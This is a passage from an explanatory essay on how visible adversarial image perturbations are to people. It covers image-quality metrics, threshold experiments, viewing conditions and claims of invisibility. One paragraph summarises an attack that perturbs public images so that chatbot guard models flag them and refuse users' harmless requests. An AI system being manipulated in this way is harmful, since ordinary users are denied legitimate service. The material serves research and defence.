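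On plain grey, alternate columns of ±8 have a variance of 64 and the original has none, so SSIM is 58.5/(64 + 58.5), or 0.48, where 58.5 is the usual constant for 8-bit pictures. The same columns over an unrelated texture with a variance of 1,600 give an SSIM of 0.98. The formula therefore reproduces a kind of masking.

SSIM can be misleading when the picture changes size. Enlarging the striped grey picture ten times by repeating pixels raises its SSIM from 0.48 to about 0.78, because most windows of the standard size now fall largely inside a single stripe. A higher SSIM means greater similarity to the original, yet for a viewer at 60 cm the stripes have gone from barely detectable to 37 times their detection threshold.

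LPIPS passes both pictures through a neural network trained to recognise objects, then weights the differences between the network's internal responses to fit people's judgements of similarity. It has no setting for viewing distance either. Attacks are built to disturb this kind of network, so a perturbation might change the LPIPS score for reasons unrelated to its visibility.

Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Do image and video quality metrics model low-level human vision?*, tested 33 such measures on the simple patterns that vision scientists use. They checked how each measure's response changed with the fineness and brightness of a pattern, and with the contrast of a background that masked it. Because most of the measures have no setting for a screen, the researchers had to assume one with about 60 pixels per degree and a white of 100 cd/m². Higher scores mean closer agreement with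 human vision:

| Measure | Fineness | Brightness | Masking by stripes | Masking by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ColorVideoVDP* | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| S-CIELAB | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| MAD | 0.13 | not measurable | 0.53 | 0.42 |

SSIM scores badly on fineness because it responds most strongly to the finest patterns, which people see worst. LPIPS handles masking remarkably well for a measure not trained on it. The first two figures for *ColorVideoVDP* overstate its accuracy, because the human reference for those tests was *castleCSF*, the same sensitivity model it uses. The masking figures come from separate experiments with viewers, and HDR-VDP-3 does better on those.

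### How far can the predictions be trusted?

Fezza and colleagues tested 15 measures on adversarial images in a laboratory study, and MAD matched viewers' ratings best. Yet MAD is among the worst in the table on fineness. The two results are compatible because everyone in the laboratory sat at the same distance from the same screen, so a measure could rank the pictures well without being able to predict what would happen at another distance. The study did not include HDR-VDP or S-CIELAB, and *ColorVideoVDP* did not yet exist.

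*ColorVideoVDP* was trained and tested on compression faults, transmission errors, display faults and general image damage, but not on adversarial attacks. In the main study of the display faults, 77 people took part with their heads on a chin rest 73 cm from a calibrated monitor. One of these faults resembles a noisy attack. It imitates a panel with slightly uneven pixel brightness by randomly changing the light of each pixel and colour channel, with a standard deviation of 6% to 9%. On mid-grey, an attack whose changes spread evenly between −8 and +8 alters the light by a similar amount, about 8%. The program may therefore work reasonably well on random-looking attacks. Attacks that add parts of another object are further from its training data, and it does not take account of what a picture shows.

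A test with changing viewing conditions gives a better idea of the likely errors. Mikhailiuk, Ye and Mantiuk (2021), in *The effect of display brightness and viewing distance*, measured how strongly they could compress 20 photographs before people noticed, at two distances and two brightness levels. They then asked how well existing programs predicted those limits on the 0-to-100 quality scale that JPEG and WebP encoders use:

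| Program | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| DPVM, a neural network for predicting visibility | 21.9 |
| HDR-VDP-3, quality setting | 24.3 |
| HDR-VDP-3, visibility setting | 30.2 |
| SSIM, with pictures converted for distance and brightness | 35.1 |

Viewers differed from one another by about 16 points, so even the best program was less reliable than asking one more person. DPVM comes from *Predicting visible image differences under varying display brightness and viewing distance* (Ye, Wolski and Mantiuk, 2019), which found the accuracy of models like HDR-VDP "often not good enough". DPVM was the least accurate of the four leading programs on some of the photographs. Most of the programs made very large errors on pictures with smooth areas such as sky, where a faint perturbation is easiest to see.

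A visibility model is useful for comparing displays, or for finding out whether a perturbation is far above or below the threshold of visibility. If the perturbation is near the threshold, researchers need to test it with human viewers.

### Measuring a threshold

The experiment by Mikhailiuk and colleagues is a good model, although it tested compression. They checked that a 27-inch monitor followed the sRGB curve, set its white to 220 cd/m², placed it in a room with about 10 lux, and turned it to avoid reflections. For the dim condition, they put a grey filter in front of the screen and adjusted the brightness until white measured 10 cd/m². A chin rest held each viewer at 80 cm or 40 cm, which gave 60 or 30 pixels per degree. They cropped the pictures to 512 × 512 pixels and showed them at one device pixel per source pixel.

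Nineteen people with normal or corrected sight took part. In the first stage, each viewer adjusted the compression of a copy beside the original until the two looked the same, which gave a rough starting value. A grey screen appeared for half a second at every adjustment so that viewers couldn't detect the compression by watching the picture change.

The second stage used forced choice. The viewer saw four pictures, three originals and one compressed copy in a random position, and had to click on the copy. Viewers had to choose even if they saw no difference, so the result did not depend on how willing they were to report a fault. After each answer, a procedure called QUEST updated its estimate of the viewer's threshold and used it to choose the next level of compression. Each viewer made 20 to 30 choices per picture.

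The same method would work for an attack, with ε in place of compression. Guessing gives 25% correct with four pictures, so the researcher fits a curve of the form

share correct = 0.25 + 0.75 × F(ε)

where F rises from 0 to 1 as the perturbation gets stronger. A common choice of threshold is the ε at which F is one half and the viewer is right 62.5% of the time. If a viewer scored 30% at a budget of 2, 62% at 4 and 95% at 8, the threshold would be about 4.

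Varying the strength of an attack is more complicated than varying compression. An attack computed at ε = 4 may have a different pattern from one computed at ε = 8. Halving the ε = 8 perturbation keeps its pattern, but the result may no longer fool the classifier. Researchers have to choose one method and report which they used.

A threshold for one viewer also differs from a threshold for a group. Mikhailiuk and colleagues fitted a normal curve to the individual thresholds and set the group threshold at the point where a quarter of people would notice the compression. They chose a quarter instead of half because the most attentive viewers found faults that others missed.

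The brighter screen and the shorter distance both made compression easier to see, and brightness seemed to matter more than distance. The size of the change varied from picture to picture, and dimming the screen made little difference when the visible faults were in bright, smooth areas. So no single correction factor can convert a threshold from one screen to another for every photograph.

### Side by side, flickering or alone

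How people compare pictures also affects the threshold. HDR-VDP-3 has separate settings for pictures shown side by side and pictures that alternate in the same place every half second, and Mantiuk and colleagues calibrated the settings on different sets of measurements.

To compare pictures side by side, a viewer has to look at a spot in one, remember it and find the same spot in the other. Visual memory loses faint detail during that eye movement. If the pictures alternate in the same place, only the perturbation changes, so the viewer no longer has to search or remember. Vision is also very sensitive to this kind of flicker. According to Hammou and colleagues, sensitivity peaks at about eight cycles per second, and flicker removes much of the eye's usual insensitivity to very coarse patterns. Soft shading across a whole sky, which people might overlook in side-by-side pictures, can therefore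 become obvious when the pictures alternate.

A viewer who sees only one picture has no original to compare it with, so they may see the perturbation clearly but attribute faint grain to the camera or an odd colour to the lighting. Thresholds are therefore usually lowest with flicker and highest for single pictures, although the gap depends on the perturbation. Viewers can notice a bright spot in a black area without seeing the original, but would find it almost impossible to detect a slight darkening of the whole picture that way.

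Each arrangement suits a different claim. If a paper claims that two images are indistinguishable, the test should use flicker, because anyone who has both files can alternate them. If it claims that a moderator would not notice an uploaded picture, the test should show altered pictures one at a time, mixed with ordinary ones, to people who have not studied examples of the attack.

### What the standards require

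The International Telecommunication Union's BT.500 recommendation describes how to collect ratings of television pictures. It calls for a dim room with a neutral background, at least 15 viewers with tested sight, and sessions of no more than half an hour. In one method, viewers see the original and then the altered version, and rate the damage on a five-point scale. Fezza and colleagues used this scale but showed the pictures side by side. They split their test into three sessions of up to 20 minutes and never showed the same scene twice in a row.

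Television standards often set the viewing distance so that one pixel covers one sixtieth of a degree, or 60 pixels per degree. For a 1920 × 1080 screen, this distance is about 3.2 times the height of the picture. Ashraf and colleagues measured a limit of sight above 60 pixels per degree, so a viewer at this distance can still see some single-pixel patterns.

Ratings are imprecise for changes near the threshold of visibility, and engineers who design mild compression for cameras and display cables use a stricter test. ISO/IEC 29170-2, a standard for evaluating nearly lossless coding, includes a flicker method. The viewer sees two pictures side by side, one alternating between the original and the compressed version and the other showing only the original, and has to identify which one alternates. Guessing gives 50% correct, and testers commonly treat 75% as the threshold. Compression that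 passes is called "visually lossless", which means that people could not reliably see the loss under those conditions.

The JPEG committee's newer AIC-3 method deliberately makes faults easier to see by enlarging the pictures, exaggerating their differences from the original and adding flicker. Viewers compare two altered pictures and choose the one with the stronger distortion. The method then uses comparisons without these aids to convert the results to ordinary viewing conditions. This helps distinguish between very good pictures that would otherwise all receive the top rating.

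Zoom alone can have a large effect on visibility. By Haun's formula, single-pixel stripes at 60 pixels per degree are too fine to see at any contrast. If pixel repetition doubles the picture's width, the contrast threshold falls to 5.6%, and stripes of ±8 on mid-grey are well above it. A perturbation that viewers can't see even with zoom is very likely to be invisible in normal use. Researchers need to report any viewing aids they use, such as zoom, because a perturbation seen with them may be invisible without them.

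### Finding size and distance through a web browser

Few researchers who study attacks have a laboratory like this, and most recruit viewers online. A web page cannot directly measure a screen's physical size or the viewer's distance from it. The virtual chinrest, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates the screen size using a bank card and the distance using the viewer's blind spot.

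Bank cards have a standard width of 85.6 mm. The participant holds one against the screen and resizes a picture of a card until the two match. If the picture is then 309 pixels wide, each pixel is 0.277 mm wide, as on the 24-inch monitor.

The second step uses the place where the optic nerve leaves the eye, which has no light-sensitive cells. The participant covers the right eye and looks at a fixed mark with the left, while a dot moves away from it to the left. The dot vanishes when it enters the blind spot, on average about 13.5 degrees from the point of gaze. If it vanishes s millimetres from the mark, the distance to the screen is

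D = s / tan(13.5°)

A gap of 144 mm, or 520 pixels on this monitor, gives a distance of 600 mm.

In two laboratory studies, Li and colleagues found an average error of 3.25 cm in viewing distance, which is about 5% at 60 cm. By Haun's formula, an error of that size hardly matters for coarse patterns, changing the threshold by about 2% at 2 cycles per degree, but it changes the threshold by about a quarter at 19 cycles per degree.

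Part of the error comes from differences in where people's blind spots begin. Someone whose blind spot begins at 14.5 degrees would appear to sit 8% further away than they do. People also lean forward to inspect a picture, so one measurement at the start does not describe the whole session. Repeating the measurement between blocks of trials would at least show whether a participant had moved.

A page can also estimate display gamma by using the eye as a light meter. It shows a patch of alternating black and white lines, which from far enough away blends into a grey with half the luminance of white. Beside it is a plain patch, which the participant adjusts until the two look equally bright. If they match at code value C, the exponent of a simple power curve is

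γ = ln(0.5) / ln(C / 255)

A match at 186 gives an exponent of 2.2. An error of six code values in either direction would give about 2.0 or 2.4, which hardly affects contrasts on mid-grey. The method fails if the browser rescales the lines, because interpolation blends their code values into greys before the screen converts them to light.

The match gives only one point on the curve and no absolute luminance, so a dim laptop and a bright monitor can produce the same result. As a rough check on reflections and black level, a page could also show several very dark patches and have the participant mark the ones they can tell from black. But a poor result could come from either a bright room or a poor panel. Measuring the luminance of white and the light in the room requires a light meter.

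### What SCOOTER checks

*Scooter* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) describes the most complete procedure so far for testing adversarial images online. It is meant for unrestricted attacks, which may recolour a photograph or redraw it with an image generator, so they have no perturbation bound ε. Participants must use a desktop computer, read five colour-blindness plates correctly, and then pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Those who pass rate 106 pictures, one at a time and without the original, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty of the pictures are untouched, fifty are attacked and six are attention checks.

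Of the 128 people who signed up for the first experiment, 74 produced usable ratings after these checks. Seventeen had failed the colour test, although the recruitment site had already excluded anyone who reported being colour-blind. Fazlija and colleagues suspect that some of the 17 were not paying attention.

The most useful part of Fazlija and colleagues' study for ordinary attacks is its statistical method. Many studies look for a difference between clean and attacked pictures and call the attack invisible if they find none, but a small study can miss a real difference. If viewers in a two-choice test are right on 52 of 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 62%, so they might well have seen the attack some of the time. With 520 right out of 1,000, it runs from 49% to 55%. Fazlija and colleagues therefore use an equivalence test. They decide in advance that a gap of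 up to 0.2 rating points is too small to matter, and an attack passes only if the data show that the gap is smaller.

None of the six attacks passed in tests with a total of 346 participants. The best attack received an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs in the same experiment. In the four experiments with more obvious attacks, real photographs averaged between 0.92 and 1.03. Attacks that were harder to spot made participants doubt the real photographs too, so an image's rating depends partly on the other images in the test.

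SCOOTER controls who takes part and how carefully they answer, but has much less control over their viewing conditions. Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control participants' surroundings and that different screen resolutions can affect perception. A participant can pass every check while using a dim laptop beside a window. These differences probably matter little for an attack that turns a lizard red, but a fine-grained perturbation with a budget of 8 could be obvious to one participant and invisible to another. Adding the card and blind-spot measurements would let researchers compare people who saw the images at different sizes.

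### What a visibility claim should state

The left-hand column below lists the details another researcher would need to repeat or recalculate a result. The example uses pixel columns that alternate between +8 and −8 as a simple stand-in for an attack at ε = 8/255, and its result is calculated.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Image and perturbation | Plain grey (128), 224 × 224 pixels, alternate columns changed by ±8, saved as an 8-bit PNG |
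| Screen | 24-inch monitor, 1920 × 1080 pixels, 8 bits per channel, sRGB curve |
| White and black | 100 and 0.1 cd/m² |
| Room light | 200 lux, of which the matt screen reflects 0.64 cd/m² |
| Size and scaling | 6.2 cm wide, one device pixel per source pixel |
| Distance | 60 cm, or 38 source pixels per degree |
| Task and viewing time | Detect the stripes on a plain field, looking straight at them, with no time limit |
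| Viewers and criterion | None tested; the threshold is the contrast that an unbiased viewer reports on 84% of trials |
| Result | Contrast of 13.0%, about equal to the threshold by Haun's formula and about 4.5 times the threshold implied by the higher limit of sight |

In a figure caption, this could read, "At 60 cm from a 24-inch, 1920 × 1080 monitor with a white luminance of 100 cd/m², in a room lit at 200 lux, the unenlarged pattern is calculated to be at or above the visibility threshold." A study with viewers would replace the last two rows with the number of viewers, their measured threshold and its margin of error.

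## Which visibility claims hold when the viewing conditions are unknown?

Few published claims about visibility specify the screen, viewing distance or picture size. How much a reader can conclude from a claim without these details depends on its wording. "This perturbation is invisible" and "attack A is less visible than attack B" are both predictions about what people will see. "Some viewer will see it" is a much weaker prediction, and "ε is only a mathematical radius" is not a prediction about viewers at all.

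### "This perturbation is invisible"

A claim that a perturbation is invisible, made without stated viewing conditions, covers every screen, distance and enlargement, so a single viewer who sees the perturbation refutes it. On a plain background, almost no regular pattern that an 8-bit file can store would stay invisible under all those conditions. For example, stripes of ±1 level around mid-grey, enlarged to 2 cycles per degree, have about five times the contrast that Haun's formula requires for visibility.

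A claim that a perturbation is invisible under unknown viewing conditions is certainly true if rounding has returned the file to the original. It is also believable for an attack that changes one or two per cent of the values in a textured photograph by one code value each. At a budget of 8 code values, the claim can apply only to particular photographs in ordinary use.

Narrower visibility claims are easier to defend. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election-security experts examined physical adversarial examples and voted on which noise levels were imperceptible. The majority chose 16/255 for the L-infinity attack and 64/255 for an attack that also limits how many pixels change. A majority needs only four of the six votes, so up to two experts may have seen noise that the paper counts as imperceptible. The values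 apply only to the objects the experts examined, and the same files could look quite different when enlarged on a monitor.

### "Attack A is less visible than attack B"

A claim that one attack is less visible than another can be wrong on an unknown screen, even when both are viewed on it, because the screen affects fine and coarse patterns differently.

Suppose a photograph 1,000 pixels wide includes a large area of plain mid-grey sky. Attack A adds a checkerboard of single pixels at ±8. Attack B adds soft blotches, alternately light and dark in a chessboard pattern, each 16 pixels wide and reaching ±3. A is the larger perturbation by both the L-infinity and the L2 norm. A's PSNR is about 30 decibels and B's is about 45, where a higher value means a closer match to the original.

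Each pattern consists mainly of two sets of diagonal waves. On mid-grey, each set has a contrast of about 10.9% for A and 2.5% for B. Their spatial frequency is

f = √2 × P / N

where P is the number of source pixels per degree and N is the number of pixels in one light-dark cycle along a row, 2 for A and 32 for B. One viewer enlarges the picture eight times by pixel repetition on the 24-inch monitor at 60 cm, which gives 4.7 source pixels per degree. Another holds the phone at 30 cm and sees one device pixel per source pixel, or 95 per degree. The thresholds come from Haun's formula, and the one for the coarsest pattern is rough.

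| Display | Attack | Cycles per degree | Threshold | Contrast as a multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, enlarged eight times | A | 3.3 | 0.4% | about 25 |
| Monitor, enlarged eight times | B | 0.2 | 0.7% | 3 to 4 |
| Phone, original size | A | 67 | none | invisible |
| Phone, original size | B | 4.2 | 0.5% | 5 |

A is much easier to see than B on the monitor, but only B is visible on the phone. This reversal does not depend on the exact thresholds. Even with the 0.35% threshold for 2 cycles per degree, B would reach only seven times its threshold on the monitor. On the phone, A is too fine even for the sharpest-eyed viewers Ashraf and colleagues tested, who could see detail up to about 60 cycles per degree. If a browser draws each source pixel as 3 × 3 device pixels, some people may see A on the phone, but B remains easier to see.

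*IllusionPIN* (2017) describes a phone keypad that uses this effect. The keypad blends a fine image with a coarse one so that the owner and someone looking on from further away see different digits. The paper's geometric analysis treats viewing distance as the main factor in what a person sees, ahead of viewing angle.

Published rankings of attacks rarely account for such reversals. *AdvAD* (2025) reports an average L-infinity norm of 0.014 for its attack, or about 3.6 8-bit code values if pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, and an average L2 norm of 1.34. Both are about half the norms of SSAH, a competing attack. But SSAH concentrates its changes around edges and texture, which help to hide them, while AdvAD spreads its changes uniformly. AdvAD's perturbation could therefore be more visible in a smooth area such as a clear sky, even though it is smaller. A second version, AdvAD-X, has an even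 smaller perturbation, but its reported strength is for floating-point data, and a viewer would see the image only after its pixel values were rounded.

A ranking holds if one perturbation is a weaker copy of the other. If every change in B is half the corresponding change in A, distance, blur, enlargement and room light reduce both in nearly the same proportion, so anyone who can see B should also be able to see A. Sen and colleagues relied on this order in their test of just noticeable changes, where each step scaled up the same fixed pattern. Most exceptions involve the smallest pixel changes, where rounding can erase part of the weaker copy or a 6-bit panel can show ±1 and ±2 with equal contrast.

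The same reasoning should extend to some perturbations with different patterns. If perturbation A has more contrast than perturbation B at every spatial frequency, in every colour direction and in every part of the picture, B is very unlikely to be more visible than A on any screen. Researchers can check the contrast condition from the image files. If A is stronger at some frequencies and B at others, which one is more visible may depend on the display.

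*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) recommends comparing attacks over a range of budgets instead of at a single ε. The paper counts a stronger attack as stealthier because it can match a weaker one's success rate with a smaller budget. Judging stealth by budget is reasonable for one attack at several budgets, provided that its pattern stays much the same, but it can fail between different attacks, as with A and B. The paper acknowledges that its imperceptibility scores come from image-quality measures, not human judgement.

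An attack's success rate can't replace such judgements either. Fazlija and colleagues tested whether the attacks that transferred best to other models were also the hardest for people to spot, and found no general link.

### "Some viewer will see it"

The claim that someone could see a perturbation on some display needs only one person and one favourable display, so it is true of most perturbations that leave a regular pattern in a smooth area. It is also nearly impossible to refute, because even if twenty people see nothing, another may have sharper eyes or a bigger screen.

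It becomes more useful with a number attached. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, suggest treating distinguishability as a probability, since some attacks benefit from being harder to notice without having to escape everyone. Suppose that one viewer in a hundred would notice a perturbation under the conditions in which people actually see it. If viewers notice it independently of one another, the chance that at least one of n viewers does so is

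1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each viewer independently has a 1% chance of noticing a perturbation, the chance that at least one notices is 63% for 100 viewers and over 99.99% for 1,000. An attacker who posts a picture publicly is therefore much more likely to have it noticed than one who shows the same file to a single guard, though whoever notices may not care.

### "ε is only a mathematical radius"

Claims that concern only the image file hold on every screen. If two defences face the same attack at ε = 8/255 on the same pictures, their accuracies can be compared whether or not anyone can see the perturbations. Viewing conditions also don't affect a proof that a network's prediction cannot change within a given radius, or a study of how strongly its output responds to small changes in the input.

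Researchers already use budgets that allow clearly visible changes. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a defence by Mądry and colleagues for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, that allows pixel changes of up to 0.3 of the range, or about 76 code values. The test is still valid because the digits usually remain readable.

Scoring robustness under a norm limit does require the original label to stay correct. This is a weaker condition than invisibility, but it still depends on how people would label the picture. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm limit as an easy-to-score toy problem. A picture close enough to a labelled one is given the same label, so nobody has to label it again. Bartoldson and colleagues' mislabelled images show that this shortcut sometimes fails on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A lead of one or two percentage points between robust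 classifiers may therefore partly reflect pictures whose official label is no longer right.

A radius is also a poor guide to security, because a defence that ranks first at its chosen ε can still fail against an attacker who ignores ε. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST defence by altering only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of the change. The defence's accuracy fell to zero, although the digits were still easy to read. Drawing random lines across the digits also caused errors, typically after only six attempts.

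### Were adversarial examples ever meant to be invisible?

Elsayed and colleagues say people commonly misunderstand adversarial examples as being imperceptible by definition. They use Goodfellow's definition, which is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. They also argue that requiring imperceptibility would rule out their own subject, adversarial examples for people, because any change that alters what people take a picture to be also alters what they perceive.

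Other early work included human perception in its requirements but measured it by the labels people gave. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) requires that an altered digit still look to people like the original class. The researchers tested this by asking 349 online participants whether each sample was a digit and, if so, which one. Some attacks changed up to about 14% of a digit's pixels, or 112 of 784. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, quote the paper's conclusion that people "cannot perceive the perturbation". They note that this conclusion rested on people giving the same answer as before. People can give the same answer even when they clearly see the noise.

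The broad definition determines which inputs count as adversarial, but many papers' arguments still depend on invisibility. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, calls it crucial for practical attacks that must go unnoticed. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) lists three things that determine whether an attack works in practice: visual stealth, surviving image compression, and escaping automatic detection.

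*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on guard models, which screen pictures and text before a chatbot receives them. An attacker alters harmless pictures so that a guard model will flag them as unsafe, then posts them on public sites. People who download the pictures and use them in ordinary requests find that the service refuses. The attack succeeded up to 84% of the time. Shi and colleagues require the changes to be imperceptible so that the pictures continue to circulate, and they enforce this by keeping ε small. The success rate does not depend on whether people can see the changes. A small ε alone cannot establish that nobody will notice them, because that also depends on where people view the pictures.

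### Who controls the viewing conditions in an attack?

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they may submit. In the strictest case, indistinguishable perturbation, the attacker is given a picture and may only make changes that no person can detect. A content-preserving attacker may change the picture visibly if it still shows the same thing. Others may submit any picture that looks genuine, any picture that contains the required content, or anything at all. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need indistinguishable changes and found no compelling example.

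*SoK* (2024), a later review, reports that research first concentrated on the two strictest cases and has since moved towards genuine-looking and content-constrained inputs. It models the human reviewer as a function that takes an image and returns 0 or 1. The function doesn't take the screen or viewing distance as input, so it always returns the same answer for the same file, even though a real reviewer's answer can change with either.

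**An inspector** controls the display and can choose the worst conditions for the attacker. Sen and colleagues describe an inspector who removes suspicious items before they reach the classifier. Besides zooming in, the inspector can raise the contrast. A fivefold increase turns a ±2 pattern into ±10, which on mid-grey has a contrast of about 17%. It also strengthens the photograph's own texture fivefold, so it helps mainly in smooth areas. An inspector who has the original can subtract one file from the other and find every change. But these tools help only if the inspector has a reason to use them. Gilmer and colleagues point out that detection depends on how long people have and whether they are motivated to look for differences. Someone who checks thousands of uploads a day may spend a second on each.

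**A casual phone user** sees the picture as the app displays it, and neither the user nor the attacker has much control over that. Shi and colleagues' scenario depends on such users. Many would see the picture on a high-density screen, where fine grain is hard to make out, but some would open it on a laptop or zoom in to crop it. They have never seen the original, so the attacker probably needs only a picture that doesn't arouse suspicion, even if its grain is visible.

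Some viewers want the attack to succeed. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirated stream of a boxing match, altered so that a copyright filter fails to recognise it. The audience will accept odd cropping or a large border, so the attacker has no reason to hide the changes from them.

**An attack may have no human viewer.** A thief who tries to unlock a stolen phone with a false face only has to get past the phone's face recognition. Guards at an entrance see a visitor's face directly rather than on a screen, so a disguise has to work in person and pixels per degree don't matter. If a driver alters a number plate to confuse a traffic camera, a person may review the photograph, and Gilmer and colleagues expect such a driver to prefer a spray or fake mud that also keeps the reviewer from reading the plate.

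Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018, before public chatbots accepted pictures. The scenario from Shi and colleagues comes closer to needing stealth than most of the 2018 examples, but it does not require the two pictures to be indistinguishable to every possible viewer.

### Does invisibility show that people and machines see differently?

A perturbation that a person cannot see can change a network's answer. Some researchers take this as evidence that networks and people recognise objects in fundamentally different ways. Zhou and Firestone reply that the cause may instead be the limits of the eye or "even of display equipment". A network receives the pixel values directly, while a person receives light from a screen through a lens and a retina. If the pattern is lost on the way, it never reaches the part of the brain that recognises objects, so the person's failure to see it is not evidence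 about how that part works.

The earlier examples support this reply. The checkerboard in attack A is invisible on the phone but obvious on the enlarged picture, even though the network receives the same numbers both times. If zooming in removes a difference between people and the network, that difference cannot be in how people recognise objects.

Zhou and Firestone therefore tested other kinds of adversarial image, mostly with plainly visible patterns. They told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name. When shown abstract patterns that a network had classified as objects such as bagels and pinwheels, people chose the network's label over a random one 74% of the time. With 48 labels to choose from, about 90% of people picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.

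In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these results and found much weaker agreement. In the test with 48 labels, people chose the network's label for about 10% of pictures, against 2% by chance. Zhou and Firestone's way of counting would classify about 45% of blindfolded participants as agreeing with the network. In a new experiment, Dujmović and colleagues offered the network's label alongside three wrong labels that shared a colour or shape with the picture, such as "table lamp" for a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano. Agreement fell to 28.5%, against 25% by chance.

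They also give two reasons why limited eyesight cannot be the main explanation. First, people agreed with the network on some pictures made by the same method but not on others, and nothing suggests that only the second group relied on details too faint to see. Second, networks also fail when an attacker changes an object's colour or turns it to an unusual angle, and anyone can see those changes.

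These are good arguments that people and networks differ, but they do not justify inferring that difference from a perturbation's invisibility. Zhou and Firestone's point about eyesight concerned perturbations like the panda's, and Dujmović and colleagues' evidence comes from pictures whose patterns people could see. Elsayed and colleagues observe more directly that people find no meaningful structure in the panda's perturbation even when it is magnified enough to be visible. This is better evidence of a difference than the original invisibility, because people can see the pattern.

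Eyesight may still account for part of the gap. *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes networks trained on pictures that were blurred and less colourful away from a chosen point, roughly as in human vision. This training made the networks harder to fool, which suggests that ordinary networks are vulnerable partly because they receive and learn to use fine detail that a person looking at the same picture would not see.
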